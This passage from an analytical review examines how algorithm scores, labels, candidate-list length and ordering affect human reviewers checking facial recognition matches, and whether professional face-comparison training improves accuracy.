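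Stewart and Kukucka also describe earlier experiments in which beliefs about people changed how alike their faces seemed. Charman and colleagues showed mock investigators four suspects and a computer-made composite of the culprit's face. The investigators thought the composite looked most like the suspect they were told two eyewitnesses had implicated, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random. Bressan and Dal Martello found that people judged an adult and a child to look more alike if they believed the two were related, and that this belief affected their judgments more than whether the two were actually related. An investigator who learns about a candidate's record before comparing the faces may therefore honestly see a closer resemblance.

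### How a label shifts the criterion

Many systems convert the score into a decision. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of such decisions on 376 volunteers in Maryland, 33 of whom they excluded for misjudging pairs of celebrities. The volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. In half of the pairs, both faces belonged to the same person. A control group saw only the faces. The others saw each pair with a green label, "same person", or an orange one, "different people", and believed that a computer or another human had made the decision. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of the truth, and each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the other label for the rest.

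Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces showed different people to certain that they showed the same person. In the table, an answer counts as "same" if the volunteer was at least somewhat certain that the faces showed the same person.

| Label | "Same" on mated pairs | "Same" on non-mated pairs | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
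| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well as before, with differences in d' within the margin of error. But their criterion, or how much likeness they required before answering "same", clearly differed between the two labels. The effect was modest, with the average answer moving by 0.39 of a step. The shift was "a full step along the response scale", as the abstract describes it, only in the middle of the scale.

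Whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human made almost no difference. When a computer had supposedly made the decision, wrong "same" answers were 8.7 percentage points more common with the "same person" label than with the other label. When a human had, the difference was 8.3 points. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked said they did not trust other people to identify a person, while 8% said this about computers. An investigator usually receives a colleague's conclusion rather than the algorithm's, and the colleague's conclusion may be just as hard to set aside.

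These figures also show how a shift in the volunteers' criterion can raise their accuracy when the algorithm is right and lower it when the algorithm is wrong. If every label had been correct, the volunteers would have answered "same" to 72% of mated pairs and 17% of non-mated pairs, and their d' over the whole test would have been 1.54, up from 1.39. If every label had been wrong, their d' would have been 1.09. In both cases their eyesight and attention stay the same, and only their criterion moves, in the direction of the label on each pair. A rise in accuracy or d' with an accurate aid is therefore not evidence that people have become better at comparing faces.

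If the percentages in the table are accurate and half the pairs are mated, labels would raise overall accuracy only if they were right more than about 71% of the time. Face recognition algorithms easily beat that on ordinary pairs. For a candidate list, however, the relevant accuracy is how often the label is right for the candidates the reviewer sees. If the software marks everyone on the list as a possible match and the suspect is not in the gallery, every label is wrong. By the figures in the table, the reviewer would then accept 25% of wrong candidates instead of 19%. When the suspect is on the list, the same label would raise the chance of accepting him by only two percentage points.

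Telling people to ignore a label may not be enough. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) had people match faces that were already labelled with a decision, as at a passport gate. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua and colleagues, 2025), the labels were right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest, and people followed them even when told to disregard them. Fysh and Bindemann found that accuracy fell on the wrongly labelled pairs in all three of their experiments, and suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces. However, d' did not change in Howard and colleagues' experiment, which counts against that explanation because distracted people should have become worse at telling the faces apart.

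An algorithm's decisions influence people more when the faces are harder to judge. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, compared people's ratings of masked and unmasked faces in two studies, again with decisions that did not come from a real algorithm. The decisions changed the ratings more when the faces were masked. Hua and colleagues gave 129 people time limits of 2, 5 or 10 seconds, asked for their own answer before showing them the aid's, and found that they relied on the aid more under time pressure.

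### Gains and losses with an accurate aid

In 2023, Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments on how people use an algorithm that deserves their trust, which experiments with invented labels don't show. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) summarises them. Carragher and Hancock took the decisions of a real algorithm, which had made no errors on the test, and reversed a few of those closest to its threshold. Participants knew exactly how accurate the resulting aid was. In two of the experiments, 101 people improved from 76% correct on their own to 85% with an aid that was right on 97.6% of pairs.

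That is a large gain, but people would have done much better by copying every answer the aid gave. In all five experiments, the average person with the aid was less accurate than the aid alone, because people overturned many of its correct decisions and missed some of the wrong ones. They performed equally well with the aid whether its errors fell on pairs that people find easy or hard. This is surprising and somewhat worrying, because the usual argument for human review is that a person will catch obvious mistakes.

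The same research group then asked whether trust in an aid explains who benefits from it. They had 160 Americans match 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with an aid that was right on 95% of pairs, and told them how accurate it was. Average accuracy rose from 82% alone to 91% with the aid. Before using the aid, 130 participants said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not. The median improvement was 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 points among the others.

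The aid's mistakes also misled people more if they trusted it. Without the aid, both groups correctly answered about 78% of the pairs it got wrong. When its wrong decision appeared below the faces, accuracy fell to 53% among those who trusted it and 67% among those who did not. Each person saw only two such pairs, so these percentages are rough, but they illustrate why average accuracy is a poor measure of a safeguard. Someone who trusts the aid gains about four correct answers in 40 and loses about half of one on the pairs the aid gets wrong. Their total score rises even though they become worse at catching the algorithm's errors, which is the job police employ reviewers to do.

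People with the same score can also review decisions very differently. Thirty-seven participants scored exactly 95%. Eight of them accepted every decision, including the two wrong ones, while another eight corrected both errors but wrongly overturned two correct decisions. Only 15 of the 160 participants got everything right with the aid.

### A score compared with a bare label

The experiments so far mostly showed people the algorithm's decision. Mueller and colleagues compared showing the decision with showing the similarity score behind it, using the real output of an algorithm that made no errors on the test. They recruited Londoners and built a set of 160 pairs of male faces to match the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare at a border. Participants knew that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and that the algorithm had been over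 99.9% accurate on similar faces. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 with the threshold at 0.5. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Everyone judged each pair first without the output and then with it, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same".

The output raised d' substantially (partial eta squared 0.60) and by about the same amount in both groups, though nobody reached 100%. The group that saw labels set its criterion further towards "match" (p = 0.003, partial eta squared 0.08) and therefore accepted more of the mismatched pairs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that systems should always show users the score.

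The result about the criterion calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers tested the two groups in separate experiments, one after the other, so they did not assign people at random to scores or labels. The label group also leaned towards "match" even in the answers they gave before seeing the output for each pair. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to learning, since people come to expect "match" after it has appeared nine times out of ten. The label group's criterion did fall quickly, within the first quarter of the test, while the score group's fell gradually.

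However, a third group of 111 people judged the same pairs without hearing of any algorithm, and their criterion did not differ significantly from that of the label group. The score group was more cautious than this third group (d = 0.36, a fairly small effect). Labels may therefore have had little effect, while scores may have reduced a tendency to answer "match" that people develop anyway when nearly every pair matches. This interpretation is at least as favourable to scores, but it weakens the case against labels.

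The results on confidence are clearer. For each pair, Mueller and colleagues measured how far people moved along the scale after seeing the output, as a share of the distance they could have moved. Going from "guess same" to "think same", for instance, counts as half, because "definitely same" is one step further. In the score group, people changed their answers a lot when the score was far from the threshold and little when it was close. The correlation between the score and the change was 0.68 for mated pairs and 0.63 for the 16 non-mated pairs. In the label group, the correlations were near zero (−0.11 and 0.06), so a borderline decision raised confidence as much as a clear one.

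The algorithm was right about every pair, including the borderline ones, so this extra confidence never led anyone to a wrong answer in the experiment. It could do so with a system that makes mistakes. Those mistakes should be most common near the threshold, where users can tell from a score, but not from a label, that the result is borderline.

On a police list of 20 candidates, at least 19 are also usually wrong, whereas nine in ten pairs matched in Mueller and colleagues' simulated border check. People who get used to rejecting faces might start to overlook the right one, and this experiment doesn't show whether scores would correct that. The wrong candidates on a police list are also there because they scored high. In the experiment, every mismatched pair scored below the threshold, so participants never saw a high score for two different people.

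### Scores that did not help

Other experiments have found no benefit from showing scores. In one of five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, participants who saw both the score and the decision did no better than those who saw only the decision. Mueller and colleagues point out that these participants could answer only "same" or "different", which would hide any effect on confidence.

*Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, tested the effect of showing people dissimilarity scores, where a higher number means the faces are less alike. Thirty-two students judged 40 pairs of faces. Some saw the score beside each pair, with no label, and the others did not. Students who saw scores were less accurate on both mismatched pairs (60% against 68%) and matched pairs (65% against 68%), but these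 differences were not statistically significant.

Ng does report a significant fall in d' (p = 0.024). But the published test has 62 degrees of freedom, and 32 people in two groups should give 30. If the analysis counted everyone twice, the corrected difference would not be significant either. The algorithm was also weak. It scored a random matched pair better than a random mismatched pair only 74% of the time, which is about as well as the students did unaided. An aid like that offers little help and could easily confuse people.

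In a second experiment, Ng tested whether scores help people notice a wrong label. Ng had 36 people judge 108 pairs, 100 of them matched. Every pair had a "same" or "different" label, and half also had a dissimilarity score. The software wrongly labelled about half of the matched pairs "different". After each pair, participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. The analysis covered only the matched pairs.

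| Label on a matched pair | Correct answers with score | Correct answers without score | Trust with score | Trust without score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" (right) | 85% | 85% | 67 | 70 |
| "Different" (wrong) | 55% | 57% | 46 | 46 |

Participants trusted the wrong labels less, so they evidently noticed that something was off, but the scores did not help them notice it. The design makes this unsurprising. Ng put the wrong labels on the matched pairs with the highest dissimilarity scores, so the number appeared to confirm the label. Someone who understood the score perfectly would have trusted the wrong label more. (Those pairs were probably harder to match as well, which means that the label is not responsible for the whole 30-point drop in accuracy.)

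The same problem arises in a police search. A look-alike gets the label "possible match" because his score is high, so showing the reviewer that score adds no independent reason to doubt the label. A reviewer can use the score to recognize a borderline label, but not to tell when the algorithm has given the wrong person a high score.

Ng's experiment also concerned only the error of rejecting a true match, so it does not bear directly on wrongful arrests. In another experiment in the thesis, people using an unreliable aid leaned towards answering "match", whether or not the faces matched, and their sensitivity did not change.

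*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* used a task closer to police work, and its results are less favourable to scores. The searches were modelled on Italy's automatic image recognition system, in which people compare one face with several candidates. The paper concludes only that similarity scores might reduce the accuracy of non-experts in some screen layouts, and the result may depend on the layout as much as on the scores.

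### Whether reviewers should see the score

Stewart and Kukucka set out the most cautious policy, in which the software would show reviewers neither scores nor biographical details and would shuffle the candidates so that their order doesn't reveal the algorithm's ranking. Some fingerprint examiners have asked for the same for their own database searches. A milder version shows reviewers the score after they have recorded a decision.

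A human check is most useful as an independent second opinion. Suppose that a score is 1,000 times more probable if the candidate is the suspect than if he is not, and that a reviewer's answer of "same" is 50 times more probable. If the reviewer judged the faces without being influenced by the score, the two findings together are 50,000 times more probable if he is the suspect. If she answered "same" only because she had seen the score, they are still only 1,000 times more probable. In both cases the investigator hears that the software and a trained colleague agree, and cannot tell whether the colleague was influenced by the score.

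Those who favor showing the score reply that reviewers make many mistakes and that the algorithm often makes fewer. The algorithm also responds to partly different things than people do. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of how alike two faces looked had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the algorithm's scores on mated pairs. Theories of joint decision-making predict the best results when partners share how strong their evidence is, and a label alone doesn't include that information. If the best candidate in a gallery of 19 million scored poorly, a reviewer who sees only his photograph at the top of a list can't tell that the search found only a weak match.

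Whether to show biographical details is easier to decide, and the evidence favours hiding them during the comparison. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, these details changed whom people accused. Some forensic scientists have argued that context can make decisions more accurate. That may be true of the investigation as a whole, and the investigator can still consider the candidate's record after the comparison, so that it is counted only once.

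The experiments do not settle whether reviewers should see the algorithm's score. Random scores changed how alike faces looked to people but left their choices about evenly split. Wrong labels lowered accuracy in Fysh and Bindemann's study, which is a reason to hide the algorithm's decision but weaker evidence for hiding its score. Accurate aids, however, raised people's average test scores by about nine percentage points, and people in Mueller and colleagues' study used the scores they saw sensibly to adjust their confidence. But those tests showed one pair of faces at a time and used a nearly or completely reliable algorithm. The danger is in searches for people who are not in the gallery, because the algorithm's best suggestion is then always wrong.

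If a system has to show something, a score seems safer than "match" alone, at least for users who know where the threshold is. This conclusion is weaker than Mueller and colleagues' advice that users should always see the score. It is unclear how far this applies to trained staff. Stewart and Kukucka note that professional examiners tend to decide more cautiously than novices, which should protect candidates to some extent. But they also note that in one mock crime scene study, experienced investigators were as prone to bias as students.

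Changing the timing might resolve the dispute, since a reviewer could judge first and see the score later. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compares advice shown together with the faces to advice that is not, using 200 pairs of White and Arab men. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, also treat the design of the advice as worth studying in its own right, in addition to the algorithm's accuracy.

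### Displays without a direct test

Most of the nine ways of presenting a search result were not tested directly in these experiments. The table lists the closest experiment for each.

| Form | Nearest experiment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Mueller and colleagues' rescaled scores; Ng's dissimilarity scores | High scores on look-alikes from a large gallery |
| Percentage | Stewart and Kukucka's scores out of 100 | Truthful percentages, with the suspect on some of the lists |
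| False match rate at that score | None | Whether people mistake it for the chance of innocence |
| Likelihood ratio with verbal scale | None | Whether people understand it, with or without the size of the gallery |
| Colour band | Howard and colleagues' green and orange labels | Bands with a middle category, and labels based on real scores |
| Past frequency of error | The accuracy that participants knew their aid to have | Error rates for candidates with similar scores |
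| Quality warning | None | Whether it makes reviewers more careful or merely excuses differences between the faces |
| No number | The groups that judged faces unaided | Lists on which reviewers know that the software has ranked the candidates |
| "No reliable candidate" | Fysh and Bindemann's "unresolved" labels | An empty list, and whether users respond by lowering the threshold |

Perhaps the most important missing test is one that shows reviewers past error rates. People who knew an aid's overall accuracy still overturned correct decisions and accepted wrong ones. An error rate for candidates with similar scores might work better because it applies to the decision at hand. "96 of 100 earlier candidates with similar scores were wrong" is also much harder to read as encouragement than "73% match", although both can describe the same result.

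Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Howard and colleagues found that a "same person" label raised wrong acceptances from 19% to 25%. Researchers would need about 740 independent judgements of wrong candidates for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two displays. They would also need both lists that include the suspect and lists that don't, because if every list left the suspect out, a display that made reviewers reject everyone would look like a success.

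## Experiments on candidate lists and look-alike errors

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the non-matching faces themselves. In a police search, the algorithm selects faces for their likeness to the suspect, so few of the non-matching faces the reviewer sees look as different from the suspect as a random stranger's would.

Fingerprint examiners faced this problem earlier. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the case to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, point out that the two prints were remarkably similar, and that the FBI found such a close pair only because a computer had searched tens of millions of prints. They argue that examiners should require more similarity when a candidate comes from a large search, but they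 found no sign that laboratories had changed their practice.

### How a search selects look-alikes

A rough calculation shows how strong the effect might be. Suppose that an algorithm's scores for pairs of strangers and people's impressions of their likeness both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. If the algorithm picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 strangers, typically only one stranger in 19 would look as much like the suspect to a human. For the highest-scoring of a million, the figure would be one in 130, and for the highest-scoring of 19 million, one in 300. Even a modest gallery therefore produces fairly good look-alikes, and a huge one produces better ones.

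The correlation between the algorithm's similarity scores and human judgments matters as much as the size of the gallery. If it were 0.25, one stranger in 11 would look at least as much like the suspect as the best candidate among 19 million. An algorithm whose scores match human judgments more closely will make mistakes that people find harder to spot.

People are better able to correct the opposite error, in which the algorithm misses a true match. Barragan and colleagues note that these misses often have causes a reviewer can see, such as a mask, an injury, make-up or a bad picture. They add that earlier research that favoured combining human and machine judgements did not separate the two kinds of error, and that its results probably came mostly from people making up for missed matches. That research is therefore weak evidence that a human will stop a false match.

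### Lists of eight passport photographs

The Australian Passport Office uses facial recognition to catch applicants who already hold a passport in another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based a test on this work in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used commercial software to search real application photographs against more than a million others and kept the eight highest-scoring faces for each search. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled each list so that a face's position gave no clue to the answer. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

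In the first experiment, 36 students each worked through 300 lists within an hour, with no time limit on any one list. They answered correctly on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The second experiment included passport staff and allowed 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
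| Passport staff who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who rejected every face on every list would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff, without catching any fraudulent applicants. The staff did have some skill, since random guessing would have scored far less (about 28% for someone who declared the applicant absent half the time). But they picked so many wrong people that their overall accuracy was no better than if they had rejected every face.

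Review staff with longer service were no more accurate than their newer colleagues, even though staff who use the software check about 60 lists a day. The review staff had worked for the passport office for eight years on average. Individual staff members, examiners included, scored from 20% to 85%.

The examiners' advantage came entirely from picking fewer wrong people. On lists without the applicant, they were right about 25 percentage points more often than the other groups. On lists with the applicant, they chose the wrong face about 20 points less often, but were just as likely as the other groups to say that the applicant was absent. A safeguard against wrongful arrest should reduce wrong picks in this way. But there were only seven examiners, so the true average for such specialists could be anywhere from about 53% to 85%, and White and colleagues could not tell whether training, practice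 or natural ability made the difference.

The number of errors due to the selection effect is harder to determine. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average person makes mistakes in 10–30% of judgements on ordinary pairs of unfamiliar faces. In a talk reported in Biometric Update's *Hire the right people to be in the facial recognition loop*, White said passport officers were wrong about 20% of the time on pairs and about half the time with look-alikes from a gallery. But a list offers more chances for error than a pair does. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 10% of strangers, judging each one separately, would reject all eight only 43% of the time, even if none was an unusually good look-alike.

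A better comparison is an older experiment by Bruce and colleagues, in which people made mistakes on 30% of lists of ten faces compiled by humans. The photographs in that test were taken minutes apart, while those of the adult passport applicants were taken nearly ten years apart on average. Ageing makes a true match harder to find, but it can't explain why people pick someone from a list that doesn't include the applicant. White and colleagues also found high error rates on lists without the applicant, and concluded that software searching millions of photographs finds more confusing faces than a human searching a small collection. This seems right to me, but it is an inference from two different experiments, and neither varied the number of photographs searched.

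An unplanned finding is consistent with this. Participants were slightly more accurate when the applicant was not white (52% correct, against 48% for white applicants), although people usually make more mistakes with faces from ethnic groups other than their own. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to choose from and may have found closer look-alikes for white applicants.

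The test differs from real work in how often the right person is on the list. White and colleagues put the applicant on half of the lists, while some estimates suggest that only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. They expect staff to miss even more true matches when matches are that rare. Police reviewers may work in conditions closer to the experiment's, because a police suspect is probably much more likely to be in the gallery than a fraudulent applicant is.

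### Lists of 100

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the length of the candidate list, first with inexperienced reviewers and then with experienced ones. With lists of 100, both groups picked more wrong people and found the right person less often than with shorter lists. They also took longer and felt less confident.

The response times suggest a reason. Correct answers tended to be quick. Reviewers who had looked through the faces without finding a match often went on to guess, and were frequently wrong. Requiring reviewers to record "no match" if they find nobody after one full pass might prevent some of these errors, though Heyer and colleagues' experiment did not test this.

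The police find a suspect only if the algorithm lists him and the reviewer then picks him out, so the chance of finding him is the product of those two probabilities. A longer list raises the first probability, which is the usual argument for one, but it can lower the second. Suppose that going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the chance that the suspect is listed from 90% to 95%, but lowers the chance that the reviewer then recognizes him from 60% to 55%. The share of suspects found would fall from 54% to about 52%, and the list would include 90 more people whom the reviewer could wrongly identify.

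### Moving the true match within a list

Reviewers usually see the candidates in order of score. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the order itself sways people by giving 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 candidate lists as part of their normal casework. The examiners did not know they were in an experiment, which is rare in this field and valuable because people who know they are being tested may be more careful.

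Each list contained 10 or 20 prints. About half of the lists included the true match, which the researchers placed first, near the top, near the bottom or last. The examiners had to compare the crime scene mark with every print on the list, even after finding a match, and made 55,200 comparisons in all.

The abstract of the journal article says that the position of the matching print affected how often examiners missed it. In Dror and Wertheim's longer report on the experiment, however, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Examiners failed to identify the matching print 26% of the time when it was first, 28% when it was near the top, 31% when it was near the bottom and 26% when it was last. They did spend more time on a matching print when it was first. Among quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top. But examiners chose how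 long to spend on each print, so this doesn't prove that haste caused the errors.

The 49 wrong identifications clustered in the first two positions on the candidate lists. Of these, 37 were on lists where the examiner had marked more than one print as a match, and may have been accidental clicks. The other 12 were also mostly near the top. Dror and Wertheim attribute the pattern to rank, because some of these errors occurred even when the true match was further down the same list.

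That argument is weaker than it looks because the other prints apparently stayed in the software's order, so the wrong print at the top was usually also the most similar one. An examiner who overlooked the true match, as happened in 27% of cases, could have chosen the top print for its similarity alone.

A second experiment reordered the prints on some lists, so that the rank and score beside a print were unrelated to it. This raised the odds of missing the true match by about 47%, or from roughly a 21% chance to 28% if the two kinds of list were equally common. A third experiment found no such effect (p = 0.57). The examiners presumably believed that the ranks and scores were real, so neither result shows how they would behave if the software labeled the order as random.

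People who review faces may be more or less susceptible than these fingerprint examiners. The examiners were specialists who had to consider every candidate, while someone skimming a row of faces can easily stop at the first plausible one. The fingerprint gallery also held only about 3,000 people's prints, and Dror and Wertheim warn that it probably contained few close look-alikes. The examiners' very low rate of wrong identifications therefore can't be used to predict the error rate in searches of millions of faces.

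### Whether better algorithms make harder lists

An accurate algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be the most convincing. Clothier, Michalski and colleagues examined this possibility in *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?* (Forensic Science International, 2024). Edakoth, Howard and colleagues cite that paper in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) as demonstrating that new algorithms can make human review harder.

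Edakoth and colleagues then asked whether the threshold and the choice of algorithm matter too. They ran four commercial algorithms on good passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people. To compare algorithms whose scores have different scales, they found the thresholds that gave each one false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. No algorithm missed more than about 1% of true matches at any of these thresholds.

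The thresholds divide high-scoring pairs of strangers into three bands. For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, leaving out twins, and added three mated pairs (two photographs of the same person) to make a 12-pair test. Each of 801 untrained volunteers took one of the four tests on a tablet. They had no time limit and did not see any score or decision from the algorithm. An answer counted as "same" if the volunteer was at least somewhat certain that the photographs showed one person.

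| False match rates at the edges of the band | Non-mated pairs wrongly accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

(The middle percentage can be calculated from d' and c.) The volunteers accepted 67% of the mated pairs. Most of the decline came in the strictest band, and the difference in d' between the other two bands was within the margin of error. The look-alikes from the strictest band were harder than the pairs in the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test whose makers used both software and human judgement to choose difficult pairs. Edakoth and colleagues cite a d' of 1.64 to 1.75 for its short and long versions.

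Edakoth and colleagues attribute the fall in c to a change in the volunteers' leaning, but this is probably wrong. The pairs came in random order, and the volunteers could not know which band a pair belonged to. The calculation uses the same mated pairs for all three bands, so when people accept more of the non-mated pairs, c must fall along with d'. More convincing look-alikes are enough to explain both changes.

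At the strictest setting, the share of wrong pairs that untrained volunteers detected fell from about 91% to 79%, while the share they missed more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%. The paper's discussion also misstates this result, saying that detection rates "dropped by more than half", although the paper gives a detection rate of about 80% elsewhere.

A stricter threshold still lets fewer errors through, because it reduces the number of wrong pairs much faster than it increases the share the reviewer misses. The next table applies the volunteers' error rates to a million comparisons between different people.

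| False match rate at the threshold | Wrong pairs that reach the reviewer | Wrong pairs that the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 |

These figures are probably too high, because the volunteers judged only the hardest pairs from each band. Tightening the threshold a hundredfold would still cut accepted errors by a factor of about 30 or 40. A police force should not assume that human review removes the same share of errors at every setting.

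The experiment used pairs of good photographs, whereas police reviewers see lists and often poor stills. Its look-alikes also came from a small collection. In a gallery of 19 million, about 19 photographs of the wrong person can be expected to score above even the one-in-a-million threshold. Most of the faces on a police list of 20 could therefore be closer look-alikes than any these volunteers saw. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse on such faces, but they had too few pairs above that threshold to test this.

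### Differences between equally accurate algorithms

In the strictest band, faces selected by some algorithms fooled the volunteers more often than faces selected by others. The percentages below are calculated from the d' and c that Edakoth and colleagues report for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Wrongly accepted, least strict band | Wrongly accepted, strictest band | d', strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
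| A | 6% | 16% | 1.31 |
| B | 7% | 24% | 1.19 |
| C | 11% | 29% | 1.06 |
| D | 10% | 17% | 1.44 |

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on facial features that overlap more with those people use. In the earlier calculation, such an algorithm's scores would correlate more strongly with human impressions, and its errors would look more convincing.

However, each percentage rests on only three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each pair, so the results are good evidence of how people see those particular faces, but another three pairs from the same algorithm might have given a different ranking. One pair of exceptionally similar faces could be enough to make an algorithm seem bad. Edakoth and colleagues call for tests with more pairs. Until someone runs them, the finding that algorithms differ in this way is a promising hypothesis and not yet a good reason to buy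 algorithm D.

### What safer lists would cost

When the photographs are good, shortening the list is the change with the least downside. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the right person came first in all but 3 of 3,513 searches, so a list of five would have left out the right person in at most 3. A shorter list would miss more suspects when the image is a dark or blurred still, because the suspect may be well down the ranking. A force could estimate how many by checking how often the right person in solved cases appeared below the proposed cut in the original search. It would need cases solved by other means, because cases solved through the search include only suspects whom a reviewer managed to find.

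Unlike a shorter list, a minimum score can remove every candidate when nobody scores high enough. The National Academies note that many systems already use one. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 reduced correct first-place results by about eight percentage points, and the loss would probably be larger with poor images. Edakoth and colleagues' results point to another drawback, which is that the wrong candidates who pass a strict threshold are the most convincing ones. A reviewer who knows that a candidate has passed might be less careful just when more care is needed.

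Shuffling the candidates removes the bias toward the first position, but it also removes the useful information in the ranking. The fingerprint experiments give conflicting estimates of how much shuffling increases missed matches, from about seven percentage points to nothing. The increase should be small on a list of five, where a reviewer can study every face. On a list of 100, shuffling could put the best candidate in 60th place, and the reviewer may be tired or guessing by then. Shuffling also doesn't make look-alikes easier to tell apart. White and colleagues shuffled all of their lists, and review staff still got about half of them wrong.

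A buyer could choose an algorithm partly for how easily people catch its errors, and lose few true matches, if the algorithms on offer were as evenly matched as the four in Edakoth and colleagues' study. Otherwise the buyer has to weigh how many wrong candidates each algorithm returns against how convincing they are. If reviewers accept 29% of one algorithm's wrong candidates and 17% of another's, the first must return about 40% fewer wrong candidates to lead to the same number of false matches. The buyer would also have to check how often each algorithm leaves the right person off the list, since reviewers cannot identify a suspect they never see.

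## Tests of training and of trained examiners

Police still need someone to compare the faces even if they shorten the candidate list or change the algorithm, and the usual way to make that person more accurate is a training course. A course might improve people's ability to compare faces, teach them how the software fails, or make them willing to overrule it. Course organisers often merge these aims, but a reviewer can do well at one and badly at another. For example, a reviewer who is excellent at comparing faces may still defer to a high score, and one who distrusts the software may reject correct matches as well as wrong ones.

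Most of the evidence concerns how well people compare faces. Some experiments have measured whether people overrule a machine, but most did not train them to do it. There is even less evidence on teaching people how an algorithm fails, and most of it is indirect.

### Professional courses

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses for police, passport, border and intelligence staff. All taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, which specialists call morphological comparison. Fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult. Two gave error rates, and one cited research to support some of what it taught.

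The researchers then tested four of the courses. Trainees judged pairs of faces before and after the course, using two equally difficult sets of pairs. Control groups took the same tests but had other training in between, so any benefit from practice alone would show up in both groups.

| Course | Trainees | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of one hour | 60 students | 30 students who studied workplace safety | No gain on three tests |
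| Half a day in person | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | 42 online workers who studied conflict resolution | No gain on three tests |
| Three days in person | 32 British police staff | 20 students who took face training already known to be ineffective | Small gains on two tests, none on casework images |

The evidence against the short courses is strong. The results for the online courses were 33 to 111 times more probable if the courses did nothing than if they improved accuracy. For the half-day course, they were 5 to 14 times more probable. About half of the Australian staff had taken similar training before, but those who had not did not improve either.

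The three-day course is the most relevant to police because it introduces the slow method that facial examiners use. Its trainees improved on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, an easy standard test, and scored 93% afterwards. But on pairs that resembled their real cases, with one good photograph and one poor one, they scored 72%, while the students in the control group scored 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that the poor images may not have contained enough detail for a close comparison. Even the two gains are doubtful, because both were only just statistically significant (p of about 0.04 and 0.05) and neither would remain significant after a correction for the four outcomes the researchers tested.

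These tests are limited too, because they used pairs of faces rather than candidate lists and retested trainees immediately or a day after the course. The main results are for overall accuracy, which can hide a change in how readily people say two faces match.

After the half-day course, 93% of trainees believed they had improved, compared with 31% of the control group. If the course made trainees more confident but no more accurate, an investigator who relies on a trained colleague may give that colleague's opinion too much weight.

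### Teaching people which features to use

Professional courses tell trainees to compare features but may not tell them which features matter most. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, learned which ones do from facial examiners. In a 2017 study, examiners and novices had rated, from 1 to 5, how similar 11 features were in each pair of faces. The researchers then calculated how well the ratings of each feature predicted whether both faces belonged to the same person. For examiners, the best predictors were the ears and facial marks such as scars, moles and freckles. Novices considered these only moderately useful and preferred the eyes and the shape of the face.

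The 2021 training is a set of slides, based on this finding, that takes about six minutes to read. The training teaches people to stop looking at the face as a whole, to rely on ears and marks, and to look at particular parts of the ear such as the lobe, and it includes worked examples. A second group studied similar slides that recommended the mouth and face shape, the two features least informative for examiners. A control group read about conflict resolution.

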